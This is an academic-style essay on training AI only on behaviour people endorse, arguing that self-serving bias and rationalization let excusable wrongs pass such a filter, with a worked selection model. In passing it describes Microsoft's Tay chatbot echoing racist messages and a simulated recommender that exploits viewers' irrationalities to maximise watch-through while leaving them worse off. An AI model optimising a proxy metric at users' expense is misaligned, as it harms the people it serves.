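# Self-serving bias in what people endorse, and the limits of training AI only on endorsed behaviour

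## What it means to learn only from behaviour people endorse

Value alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Developers can write those values down as principles, or they can let a system learn them from examples of what people do. If they use examples, they don't have to state a complete morality in advance. But people often behave badly, and a system that learns from them may learn to do the same. One proposed remedy is to train only on behaviour that people endorse and leave out what they disown.

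Training AI only on behaviour people endorse assumes that their approval is a better guide than their conduct. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge facts, fairness or principles in one's own favour, is a reason to doubt this. Two related habits make the bias hard to notice in oneself. In motivated reasoning, people reason towards the conclusion they want, as far as they can make it look reasonable. In rationalization, they sincerely explain an act or belief with reasons that did not produce it. Someone who has wronged a colleague and sincerely thinks the act was fair will endorse it when asked.

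### Copying conduct and inferring goals

Writers on machine ethics distinguish top-down methods, which give a machine explicit rules, from bottom-up methods, which let it find patterns in human data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) adds hybrid methods, which balance the two. Learning from behaviour is a bottom-up method, and engineers do it in two main ways.

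Imitation learning trains a system to do what people do. In its simplest version, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a person took in it. The system has a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π(*a*|*s*) over the data. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that large language models start out this way, since learning to predict the next word of human text and the later fine-tuning on example answers are both behaviour cloning. Training does not depend on whether an action was good. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), behaviour cloning assumes that the person copied acts optimally.

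Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The system can then pursue that reward in situations its examples never covered. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) illustrates this with a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may like anchovies, or he may like tuna and think the can contains tuna.

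Either method lets developers give examples of good conduct instead of stating principles. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that someone must still make a moral decision about whose conduct to present and whether to leave out people who are clearly unethical.

### A bonus to divide

Suppose a manager gives Dana 1,000 euros to share with Ravi after the two finish a project together. They did about the same amount of work, but Dana keeps 650. She remembers her own late evenings vividly and his only vaguely, and she thinks the split fairly reflects their effort. In another office, Tom gets the same task. He tells his colleague the bonus was 600, splits that evenly and keeps the other 400, but a week later he is ashamed of himself.

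A system that clones office conduct learns from both Dana and Tom. If people in Dana's position keep more than half in seven cases out of ten, an accurate clone does so equally often. It also picks up some of Tom's lying, and more data only makes the copy more exact. Inverse reinforcement learning has a different problem, because Dana's split is consistent with two motives. She may want more money, or she may want pay to follow effort but be mistaken about who did what. If she wants more money, a system acting on her behalf should try to get her more than 650. If she wants pay to follow effort, it should give Ravi another 150.

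Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call alignment by imitation "mimetic". They contrast it with "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to things valuable in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine is as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one is always honest, apart from the exceptions that moral philosophers generally allow. Their main objection to mimetic alignment is that it commits the naturalistic fallacy, drawing a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Even if few people tell the truth, it does not follow that lying is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker also reject the extra premise that would close this gap, that machines ought to have our values, because most people cheat a little and people do not even want the values they observe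 in one another.

Two of their cases show how much what a machine learns depends on whose behaviour it learns from. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, was soon answering racist and misogynistic messages in kind. A robotic wheelchair that learned by watching pedestrians, who happened to be orderly, picked up the useful habit of keeping to the right. The authors remark that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

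### The filter as a repair

If imitating good behaviour makes an AI behave well, the natural next step is to select the behaviour it imitates. An endorsement filter does this by keeping an example of human behaviour as training data only if someone approves of it. Tom disowns his lie, so the filter removes it from the training data.

The training procedure changes only slightly. Let *e* be 1 for an approved act and 0 for any other. The system now maximises the sum of *e* × log π(*a*|*s*), so disapproved acts contribute nothing. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the general method: removing the negative examples and imitating the rest amounts to fine-tuning weighted by reward, and ordinary fine-tuning is the case in which every retained example has a reward of 1. Qin and Springenberg (2025) make the same connection in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.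 Because the approver's verdict is the reward, an approval given grudgingly or out of self-protection has the same weight as any other.

Human approval already plays a large part in training language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward function to the choices, which Sun and van der Schaar consider a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Those raters judge a machine's answers, whereas an endorsement filter requires people to judge human behaviour, sometimes their own.

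Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to this kind of selection. Trainers can keep a machine away from conduct they consider unethical, but its norms then come from the trainers' principles rather than from observed human values. Kim et al. find this reasonable if the trainers formulate the principles carefully and justify them. A supporter of the endorsement filter can reply that approvals are observable too, so nobody needs to write down a principle. But Kim et al. also point out that believing a practice is ethical does not make it so, and that some societies have both practised and condoned slavery. A filter based on such a society's approvals would have kept slavery in the data.

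The objection does not rule out a more modest claim, that what people approve of is closer to good conduct than what they actually do. If we assume that certain acts are wrong, such as lying about the size of a bonus, then how often people approve of them is a question of fact. The endorsement rate is the share of acts of a given kind that the judge approves of.

In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues gave reasons to expect that people will often misjudge their own behaviour. Drawing on behavioural economics, they write that people almost never consciously do what they believe to be immoral. Instead, people describe the act falsely, in terms that excuse it, especially after the event. Cheating also leads to motivated forgetting. Kim and colleagues use these findings to argue against imitation, because a machine that copied people would copy their excuses. The findings seem to me a bigger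 problem for an endorsement filter, because it relies on the judgement of the same people who excuse their own acts.

The claim about rationalization is too strong if taken literally, because it implies that a filter based on self-approval would remove almost nothing. People do regret some of what they do, though the paper is a short conceptual piece and gives no figures on how often.

### Values and mistakes

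The two readings of Dana's split are an instance of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function *R*, which stands for what she wants, and a "planner" *p*, which stands for the rationality and bias that turn her wants into behaviour. Together these yield her policy, *p*(*R*) = π, but an observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

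Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour need not be the right one, on any reasonable measure of simplicity. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Every sensible explanation also has a rival of about equal complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. To choose between them, a system needs premises about what people want or how they err, which it cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions.

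Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system that learns from behaviour may learn human irrationalities as if they were values and then optimise for them. They simulated a recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and is rewarded when the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that act on the user's irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. A recommender with full information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent for one that always picked the video they would like best. But the first recommender left users at about −2.4 on a scale where zero is the value of doing something else, while the second left them at about +3.

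These figures come from 150 simulated users and from formulas in which tricks and preferences have equal pull, so they don't measure how large the effect is among real viewers. The model does show how the effect arises. Watching to the end is a behaviour, and a system that maximises it will use whatever produces it.

An endorsement filter in effect supplies the normative assumption that approved acts express what a person values and disowned acts are slips. This may work tolerably well for cliff-hangers, because a viewer can notice the next morning that she would rather have gone to bed. It fails for Dana because the same misjudgement of the effort that led her to keep 650 euros also leads her to approve of having kept them, so the filter treats her mistake as one of her values.

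### Whose approval, when, and of what

Much depends on who approves the behaviour. Self-endorsement is a person's approval of their own act. It is easy to collect, and the person knows things about the act that nobody else does. The victim can also judge. Ravi knows how hard he worked, but he too has money at stake, and he might object to an even split if he had hoped for more. Kim and colleagues cite evidence of such an outcome bias, in which people judge others' conduct as less ethical when they dislike the result. Third-party rating is approval or disapproval by someone who neither did the act nor was affected by it. A third party has nothing to gain from Dana's 650 euros but may have little idea who did the work, so experiments are needed to test whether outsiders judge better on balance. Armstrong and Mindermann see some promise in third-party rating because people often agree about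 when someone else is being irrational. But agreement is a limited safeguard. Kim and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote.

What people endorse also depends on when they are asked. Dana would probably say half each if she were asked before the project how two people who work equally hard should divide a bonus. After the project, she already has 650 euros and remembers the work in a way that justifies her share. Asking for approval in advance leaves less room for rationalization and none for convenient forgetting, but people cannot approve in advance of acts they do not foresee.

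Some philosophers would go by what a person would want if she were rational and well informed, rather than by what she actually approves of. Time sheets, for example, might change Dana's mind. Gabriel notes that this approach requires "a corrective lens or filter" on the preferences we observe, and that it does little about unethical preferences, because a person can know all the facts and still want to harm others. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should follow what a person actually wants or what she would want without her false beliefs. His example is a smoker who thinks that smoking hardly affects his health.

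Finally, the judge may approve of a single act or of a kind of act. Dana approves of keeping 650 euros on this occasion, but she might well reject the general practice of taking more than half after equal work and accept the practice of paying people according to effort. Which description fits her act depends on whose account of the work one believes. The anchored approach of Kim and colleagues includes a test that limits the choice of description. The agent states her reasons in the most general form she actually relies on, then asks whether she could still carry out her plan if everyone with those reasons acted alike. A thief who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails the test, because shops would lock up their goods if everyone did the same. A filter that works on kinds of act needs a similar rule for describing them, or people will choose the description under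 which their own conduct passes.

### Removed, thinned out or laundered

Tom's lie is a crude vice, a wrong that wrongdoers usually disavow on reflection. Dana's split is a rationalizable vice, one that wrongdoers can easily justify to themselves. An endorsement filter could do one of three things to either kind of vice.

Training only on behaviour people endorse could remove all or nearly all examples of the vice from the data. Its supporters hope for this, but even then it would only partly solve the problem. As Sun and van der Schaar observe, a system that learns from a fixed set of examples is limited to the behaviour they contain. Deleting Tom's lie does not add an example of someone in his position telling the truth.

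Keeping only the behaviour people endorse could reduce the share of wrongs in the data without eliminating them. How far the share falls depends on how often people endorse a wrong compared with how often they endorse decent conduct in the same situation.

The filter could instead launder the vice, letting it through so that it is then treated as approved conduct. Nobody claims that unfiltered data show good conduct, so a developer who finds greed in them has no reason to be surprised. But once Dana's split has passed a moral check, the developer has less reason to look at it again, and anyone who complains about a system that divides money as she does will be told that people endorsed the examples. Thinning and laundering can happen together, when fewer wrongs survive but the rest are treated as approved. A filter can also remove Tom's lie and launder Dana's split in the same pass, so an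 overall figure for the bad conduct removed could look reassuring even though almost all of one kind of wrong got through.

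## Theories of why people approve of what they have done

Whether an endorsement filter catches Dana's 650 euros depends on why she approves of the split. She may approve because she would otherwise have to think badly of herself, or she may have thought it was fair all along. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have developed explanations of both kinds, which lead to different predictions about which wrongs people will endorse.

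### Discomfort after the act

In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their actions don't fit their beliefs and desires. Someone who notices the misfit before acting can act differently, but afterwards she can only change what she believes or wants. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) gives the example of someone who shoots a man and then decides that the man must have been a threat.

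In a standard experiment on dissonance, people choose between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they value the chosen item more and the rejected one less. Cushman notes that they also pick the chosen item more often in later choices, so they aren't just defending themselves to the experimenter.

The psychologist Elliot Aronson linked preferring a toaster to excusing a wrong by arguing that dissonance is strongest when an act conflicts with a person's view of herself, for instance as good or competent. *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful* (Quilty-Dunn, 2020), a reply published with Cushman's article, cites two experiments that fit this version of the theory. In one, people who chose to give someone electric shocks for wrong answers came to like that person less, but not if their self-esteem had just been lowered. In the other,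 people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. If Aronson is right, Dana approves of her split partly because she cares about being fair. A colleague who thinks of himself as greedy would feel less dissonance and might readily admit that Ravi deserved more.

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a less emotional explanation, self-perception theory. It holds that people have little direct access to their own motives and infer their attitudes from their behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's. Cushman objects that people do find dissonance unpleasant and that their preferences really change. But Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2020), in *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function*, report that most specialists accept both theories for different situations. Bem's theory applies when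 people had no firm view beforehand, and Festinger's when the act goes against a strong one. For an endorsement filter, Bem's theory implies that people tend to come to approve of whatever they happen to do, even when they have nothing to be ashamed of.

### Conclusions people can justify

Tom has at least as much reason as Dana to want to approve of himself, yet he is ashamed. Ziva Kunda's 1990 account of motivated reasoning helps explain why. What people want affects what they remember and how they weigh it, but it doesn't let them believe just anything. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016)
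 describe Kunda's limit in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, writing that even highly motivated reasoners may have to give up the conclusion they want if they can't find a minimally plausible justification. Dana can honestly recall her late evenings, but Tom knows he said the bonus was 600 euros when it was 1,000.

This limit is the best reason to think an endorsement filter could work, because it ties self-approval to the facts to some extent. But people judge for themselves what is plausible, and wanting a justification can also make them easier to satisfy. Intelligence doesn't seem to help much. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a review which found that people's bias towards their own side of an argument is largely independent of cognitive ability. They also point out that knowledgeable people have more facts from which to build a case. A developer who collected self-endorsements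 only from clever, well-informed people might therefore get more convincing excuses for conduct that is no better.

### What a flattering belief is worth

Neither dissonance theory nor Kunda's account quantifies how much people value thinking well of themselves. Since 2002 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have tried to do this by treating a person's identity as a set of beliefs about her own traits and values. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) review the research that followed in *Identity as Self-Image*. In their framework, a person has a true trait θ, such as how much she cares about fairness, but she doesn't know it for certain and instead holds a belief *I* about it. The value she places on her future, *V*, rises as that belief becomes more flattering.

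Bénabou and Henkel give several reasons why *V* should depend on *I*. People enjoy thinking of themselves as honest, and those who do may look forward to a better future. Confidence can also keep a person with weak willpower at a hard task, and people who believe in their own merits find it easier to convince others. In one version, *V* depends on the product *f*(*I*) × *A*, where *f* measures how favourable the belief is and *A* is what the person has invested in the identity, such as a career or ties to a group. The same loss of self-regard therefore lowers *V* more for someone who has invested more. If Dana had spent ten years as the office's champion of fair pay, she would have a stronger reason to approve of her 650 euros.

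People can produce the beliefs they want in several ways. They can avoid information, as Dana does if she declines to look at the time sheets. Bénabou and Henkel cite an experiment in which people who had received bad news about their relative IQ were willing to pay not to learn the full result. People can also forget unflattering facts, or give good news more weight than bad.

Suppose Dana knows that she tends to forget other people's late evenings, and she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She will then correct for the gaps in her memory, so selective forgetting can't make her beliefs too favourable on average. To fool herself on average, she must be at least partly unaware that she forgets selectively. Bénabou and Henkel think there is good evidence that people are partly unaware in this way, since those with self-serving memories do end up with inflated views of their ability.

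Wanting a good self-image can also improve conduct. If people judge their own character by their acts, they have a reason to do things that will look good to them later. Bénabou and Henkel describe how someone might give more for this reason. The endorsed data could then contain a good deal of real generosity, mostly from situations where selfishness would have been hard to overlook, along with selfish acts for which people had an excuse.

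### Keeping the standard and excusing the act

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without giving up their moral standards. A person who disengages avoids the self-reproach that would normally stop her from violating those standards. She may tell herself that the harm serves a higher purpose, describe it in mild terms, or compare it with something worse. She may shift responsibility to a boss or a group, play down the damage, or decide that the victim is to blame or hardly counts as a person.

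On Bandura's account, Dana would still say that equal work deserves equal pay, but would justify her exception by misdescribing the work. That would make her approval of general principles much more trustworthy than her approval of particular acts. Dissonance theory is less reassuring, because someone who changes her beliefs and desires to fit what she has done may also change her principles.

People can also make these excuses before the act. Brody and Costa (2020), in *Rationalization is a suboptimal defense mechanism associated with clinical and forensic problems*, cite Sykes and Matza's 1957 criminological theory that offenders "neutralize" their scruples beforehand. After a first offence, Brody and Costa add, it becomes hard to tell whether an excuse followed the last crime or prepared the way for the next. They also cite research that found rationalization to be very common among shoplifters.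 So someone with practice may be able to rationalize a wrong that looks crude to an outsider.

### Approval without a motive

People might approve of their acts simply because they did what they already thought was right. Dahl and Waltzer (2020), in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, argue that this is the normal case. They describe a study in which 81 per cent of participants judged it wrong to push one man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of those said that the man had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that he had tried to kill the five, only 27 per cent judged it wrong, so the reasons people gave had evidently influenced their judgements.

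Dahl and Waltzer also find some of the evidence for rationalization weak. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers falsely told people who had rated two holiday destinations equally that they had chosen one of them. Their rating of that destination rose by an average of 0.08 points on a six-point scale, which is a small effect, and the choice concerned only a holiday. The study of pushing a man to his death concerns a more serious act, but none of the participants had pushed anyone, so they had no conduct of their own to defend.

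Forgetting is another innocent explanation. A year later, Dana may not remember how she divided the bonus. If she usually divides things evenly, she will probably guess that she did so this time, and if she didn't, she will endorse something she never did. Guessing from habit would also lead a habitually mean person to remember a generous act as a mean one, whereas a wish to look good should produce only flattering errors. But if most people behave decently most of the time, guesses from habit will also be flattering on average.

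A high endorsement rate does not by itself show self-serving bias. If 95 out of 100 people approve of how they treated a colleague, those 95 may have treated the colleague well. To detect the bias, researchers must keep the act the same and vary who did it or who gains from it.

### When justifying becomes rationalizing

Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalization in a way that separates bias from ordinary reason-giving. On their definition, a person rationalizes when something that is not good evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes her favour it and then distorts her search for a justification. The justification she settles on doesn't mention that influence. She must accept the justification with at least minimal sincerity, so a deliberate lie like Tom's doesn't count.

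Their main example is a customer at a newsstand who receives a 20-dollar bill in her change instead of a one-dollar bill. She notices at once and keeps it. She thinks that anyone who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that the vendor has sold her wet papers, and that almost everyone keeps wrong change. If she had seen someone else do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

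Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is sometimes justified. A reader who hears that ice-cream manufacturers have found that ice cream prolongs life can reasonably assume that the study is flawed and then look for the flaw. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests for distinguishing such cases from rationalization. The first is whether the person would have stayed about as confident without her reasons. The second is whether she would have found those reasons sufficient if she had not wanted the conclusion. They treat these as symptoms of rationalization rather than a definition of it. Kunda's limit means that some rationalizers would give up the conclusion if their reasons failed, and a rationalizer may also find a good argument by luck.

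A developer can't run either test on an approval alone, because the customer's "yes, that was fine" looks the same whatever produced it. He could ask her about another customer who kept the wrong change, but this check can also fail. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that she later sees a man keep extra change in a café. She remembers deciding that it was all right for her, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is all right for him. She has nothing to gain this time and her inference is sound, but it starts from an old rationalization. Third-party raters with no stake in an act may still be influenced by the need to be consistent with what they have done or decided before.

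### Cushman's defence

Cushman argues that natural selection produced rationalization because it is useful on average, though most writers on the subject treat it as a defect. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which contain information that the reasoning mind lacks. A person who recoils from a snake by instinct may ask herself why, conclude that snakes are dangerous, and plan better afterwards. Cushman calls this a useful fiction because her explanation of why she recoiled is false, but the belief she gains from it is true.

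He compares the process to inverse reinforcement learning, with the person working backwards from her own behaviour. If *a* is the act, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might explain it, Bayes' rule gives

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*).

An explanation for an act becomes more credible if it would have made the act likely and was plausible to begin with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dana is 90 per cent sure she is fair-minded and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she did more of the work than Ravi. A fair-minded person would keep 650 euros with probability 0.9 if she had done more and 0.05 if she had not, while a greedy person would keep it with probability 0.9 either way. If Dana keeps the money and treats this as evidence, her confidence that she did more work rises from 30 to about 74 per cent. An onlooker who thinks there is only a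 50 per cent chance that she is fair-minded reaches about 45 per cent. Dana's logic is sound, but she reaches a more favourable conclusion because she started with a higher opinion of herself.

Several replies to Cushman dispute that rationalization is usually so benign. Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue in *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* that he has picked an untypical form of it. People often rationalize before they act, as the newsstand customer does, and might not go ahead if they couldn't. She rationalizes because she wants the money, not to extract information from an instinct. Because people can rationalize beforehand, their advance approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least when they are asked with the temptation already in front of them. D'Cruz (2020) suggests in *Rationalization and self-sabotage* that there may be two kinds of rationalization, one that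 draws on instincts, norms and habits and one that draws on wishful thinking. Researchers would then have to measure whether the benefits outweigh the harm. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects that rationalization is adaptive only in some domains and probably not in many important ones.

*Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making* (Altay and Mercier, 2020) argues that people rationalize mainly for an audience. It cites experiments in which people felt less dissonance, and rationalized less, when their actions were private. If Altay and Mercier are right, a developer could reduce the bias by collecting self-endorsements anonymously. Bénabou and Henkel would expect anonymity to help less, because concern for self-image also affects private decisions and anonymous survey answers.

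If Cushman is nonetheless right, a filter should not reject an act merely because the person gives a false reason for it. His example is a taboo in Fiji on eating certain seafood, most of it toxic, during pregnancy. He says most mothers follow the norm without knowing why, although Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of them told interviewers the food was risky. A filter that kept only acts with accurate explanations could discard sound customs like this. Cushman also expects people not to draw lessons from an act they can easily put down to a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. A filter based on self-endorsement would presumably discard many such acts.

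But his account also makes self-endorsement less informative than it looks. If Dana infers from the split that she must have earned her share, she has largely derived her approval from the act, which the developer already has in the data. She also reaches that conclusion by assuming that she acted rationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify that sort of assumption. Cushman calls rationalization useful in the sense that it promotes biological fitness, and taking more than one's share can be very good for fitness. He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether greater fitness is the kind of improvement they want.

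### Where the bias should be largest

Despite their differences, the motivated theories together suggest that people excuse an act when it threatens their self-image and they can find a justification they believe. Aronson, Bénabou and Tirole supply the first condition, and Kunda adds the second. Either condition alone should have little effect. Forgetting a colleague's birthday is easy to excuse, but it barely threatens most people's self-image. Tom badly needs an excuse but can't find one he believes.

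Self-serving approval needn't grow with the seriousness of the wrong. As an act gets worse, people have a stronger wish to excuse it but fewer plausible excuses, so the bias should be largest for wrongs that are serious enough to threaten their self-image but still ambiguous enough to excuse. Dahl and Waltzer, who think rationalization is rare, also expect to find it mainly in ambiguous situations. Bem and Cushman would also expect some drift towards approval even when nothing threatens the self-image.

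## A selection model of what an endorsement filter keeps

The theories disagree about how often people excuse their own wrongs, but simple arithmetic shows what any given rate would do to the training data. Sort acts into kinds, such as even splits of a bonus, splits that favour the person dividing it, and lies about its size. Let *p* be one kind's share of all acts and *e* its endorsement rate. Out of *N* acts, *Np* belong to that kind, and the filter keeps *Npe* of them. In total it keeps *Nē* acts, where *ē* is the average endorsement rate, with each kind weighted by its share. Dividing *Npe* by *Nē* gives the kind's share of the filtered data:

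*p*′ = *p* × *e* / *ē*

A vice therefore makes up a larger share of the behaviour the filter keeps whenever people endorse it more often than the average act, however wrong it is. If people endorse a vice 80 per cent of the time, its share shrinks among those who approve of nearly everything else they do and grows among those who are hard on themselves about other things. Biologists use the same formula for natural selection, with offspring in place of approvals.

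### A thousand acts

This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 acts, 700 are good, 100 are crude vices like Tom's lie, and 200 are rationalizable vices like Dana's split.

| Kind of act | Acts before | Endorsement rate | Acts kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 700 | 95% | 665 | 70% | 80.1% |
| Crude vice | 100 | 5% | 5 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Rationalizable vice | 200 | 80% | 160 | 20% | 19.3% |
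| All | 1,000 | 83% | 830 | 100% | 100% |

The filter reduces vice from 30 to 19.9 per cent of the data, but nearly all of the improvement comes from removing crude vices. Rationalizable vice falls only from 20 to 19.3 per cent, because the filter removes 40 of those acts while the whole data set shrinks by 170. Rationalizable vice therefore rises from two thirds of all vice before filtering to 97 per cent afterwards.

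If people endorsed 90 per cent of the rationalizable vices, the filter would keep 180 of them among 850 acts, and their share would rise to 21.2 per cent. Their share rises whenever people endorse more than 83.75 per cent of them. The share of all vices would still fall, to 23.6 per cent even if people endorsed every rationalizable vice, because the filter would remove the lies. A developer would therefore have to count the two kinds of vice separately to notice the problem.

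We can also treat approval as evidence about an act. In the example, people are 19 times as likely to approve of a good act as of a crude vice, so approval is strong evidence that the act wasn't a crude vice. But they are only about 1.2 times as likely to approve of a good act as of a rationalizable vice, so approval barely changes the odds between those two.

### The same filter in one situation

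All 1,000 acts must come from similar situations for the table to describe what a system that clones behaviour learns. If the 100 crude vices were all cases of shoplifting, for example, removing them would not change how the system divides a bonus.

In the office example, seven people in ten keep more than half of the bonus after equal work. If the other three split it evenly, and people approve of 80 per cent of the uneven splits and 95 per cent of the even ones, the filter keeps 56 uneven splits and 28.5 even ones out of every hundred decisions. A clone trained on them would take more than half about 66 per cent of the time instead of 70. If people approved of 90 per cent of the uneven splits, it would do so about 69 per cent of the time, still a slight improvement. When a situation offers only two options, the vice becomes more common only if people endorse it more often than the decent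 alternative. So a vice can take up more of the whole data set while becoming slightly rarer in the situations where it occurs.

### Filtering more than once

Developers may run the filter repeatedly. A model trained on approved conduct produces new examples, people approve of some of them, and the next model trains on those. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this loop for image generators. These often offer users four pictures, and the ones users choose can end up in the training data of later models. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, a picture's new probability is its old probability times a weight for how much users like it, divided by the average weight. This is the share formula again. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the model converges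 on producing only the best-liked pictures among those it could produce at the start.

With yes-or-no approval, a kind's share after *t* rounds is proportional to *p* × *e*ᵗ, if each model copies its data exactly and the endorsement rates don't change. At the original 80 per cent endorsement rate, rationalizable vice would fall from 20 per cent of the data to about 5 per cent after ten rounds. At 90 per cent, it would rise to 21.2 per cent in the first round as the crude vices disappear, then fall to 20.4 per cent in the second, because its endorsement rate would now be below the 93 per cent average for the remaining acts. If people endorsed rationalizable vice 98 per cent of the time, more often than they endorse good acts, it would reach about 28 per cent after ten rounds and 86 per cent after a hundred.

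Repetition thus removes a vice that people endorse slightly less often than good conduct and magnifies one they endorse slightly more often. Ferbach and colleagues report that mixing in real data at every round limits the drift. They also ran the loop on a standard set of small photographs, using a classifier's confidence to decide which generated images to keep, and found that retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

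### The complacent supply more of the data

The formula applies to people as well as to kinds of act. Suppose a scrupulous person and a complacent person behave alike and contribute 100 acts each. The scrupulous person endorses 60 of hers, and the complacent person endorses 95 of his. He then supplies 95 of the 155 acts in the filtered data, or 61 per cent.

This imbalance would do little harm if the two behaved alike and disapproved of their own acts at random, but they probably differ in which acts they reject. Suppose each of them commits 30 wrong acts, and she endorses 3 of hers while he endorses 26 of his. Wrong acts then make up 29 of the 155 acts the filter keeps, or 19 per cent, and nine tenths of those are his. Complacent people may also differ from scrupulous ones in how they talk, argue or treat colleagues, and the filter keeps more of the complacent people's habits too.

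A developer could correct the imbalance by giving each person's endorsed acts the same total weight. Wrongs would then make up about 16 per cent of the data. The correction would help less if most contributors were complacent, and it would not remove the 26 wrongs that the complacent man endorses.

### Inferring values from approved acts

A system that infers values responds to the filter differently from one that copies behaviour. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an act with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The difference in value between two acts is then the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that fitting such a model tends to assign higher rewards to frequent acts, even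 when those acts aren't the best.

In the office where 70 per cent take more than half, the system would infer that an uneven split is worth 0.85 units more than an even one, the logarithm of 70/30. Filtering lowers the difference to 0.68 if people endorse 80 per cent of the uneven splits and 95 per cent of the even ones. A system that maximises the inferred reward would still take more than half every time, whereas a clone trained on the filtered data would do so 66 per cent of the time. The filter would change the maximising system's behaviour only if people endorsed fewer than about 41 per cent of the uneven splits, because the even splits would then outnumber them in the data.

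Noisy rationality treats errors as random, so serious mistakes should be rare. Self-serving mistakes aren't random, because people in Dana's position repeatedly misjudge the work in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such repeated mistakes distort the inference.

A hand of poker illustrates why watching people for longer wouldn't solve the problem. Alice has very good cards and can call or fold, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Watching her play more hands wouldn't settle which goal she has, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour fits any goal already assumes that the observer knows what she would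 do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, without assumptions about how rational people are, no policy can be safe for every goal a person might have. For some goal, a system's policy will fall short of the best possible outcome by at least half as much as the worst policy could. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* explains the difficulty more briefly. It argues that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, so the rest of the information has to come from somewhere else.

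An endorsement filter is a way of trying to get the missing information by asking people. This works reasonably well for Tom. A man who cared only about money would have little reason to be ashamed of a successful lie, so Tom's shame is evidence that he wants something other than money. But Dana would approve of her split whichever reading of her motives is correct, so the system learns almost nothing from her approval.

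Even Tom's answer is useful only if someone assumes that it is sincere and accurate. His answer is itself behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. *Normative assumptions* raises the practical objection that people lie, mislead and have biases, so their opinions aren't reliable indicators of their values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can depend on details as trivial as question order. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and people have blind spots about their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore reject simply using a person's own assessment of her rationality.

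Their argument against relying on simplicity is less conclusive than the theorem, because they only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the reasonable explanation of a person's behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simple explanations might help identify the reasonable one more than they expect, though it still couldn't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

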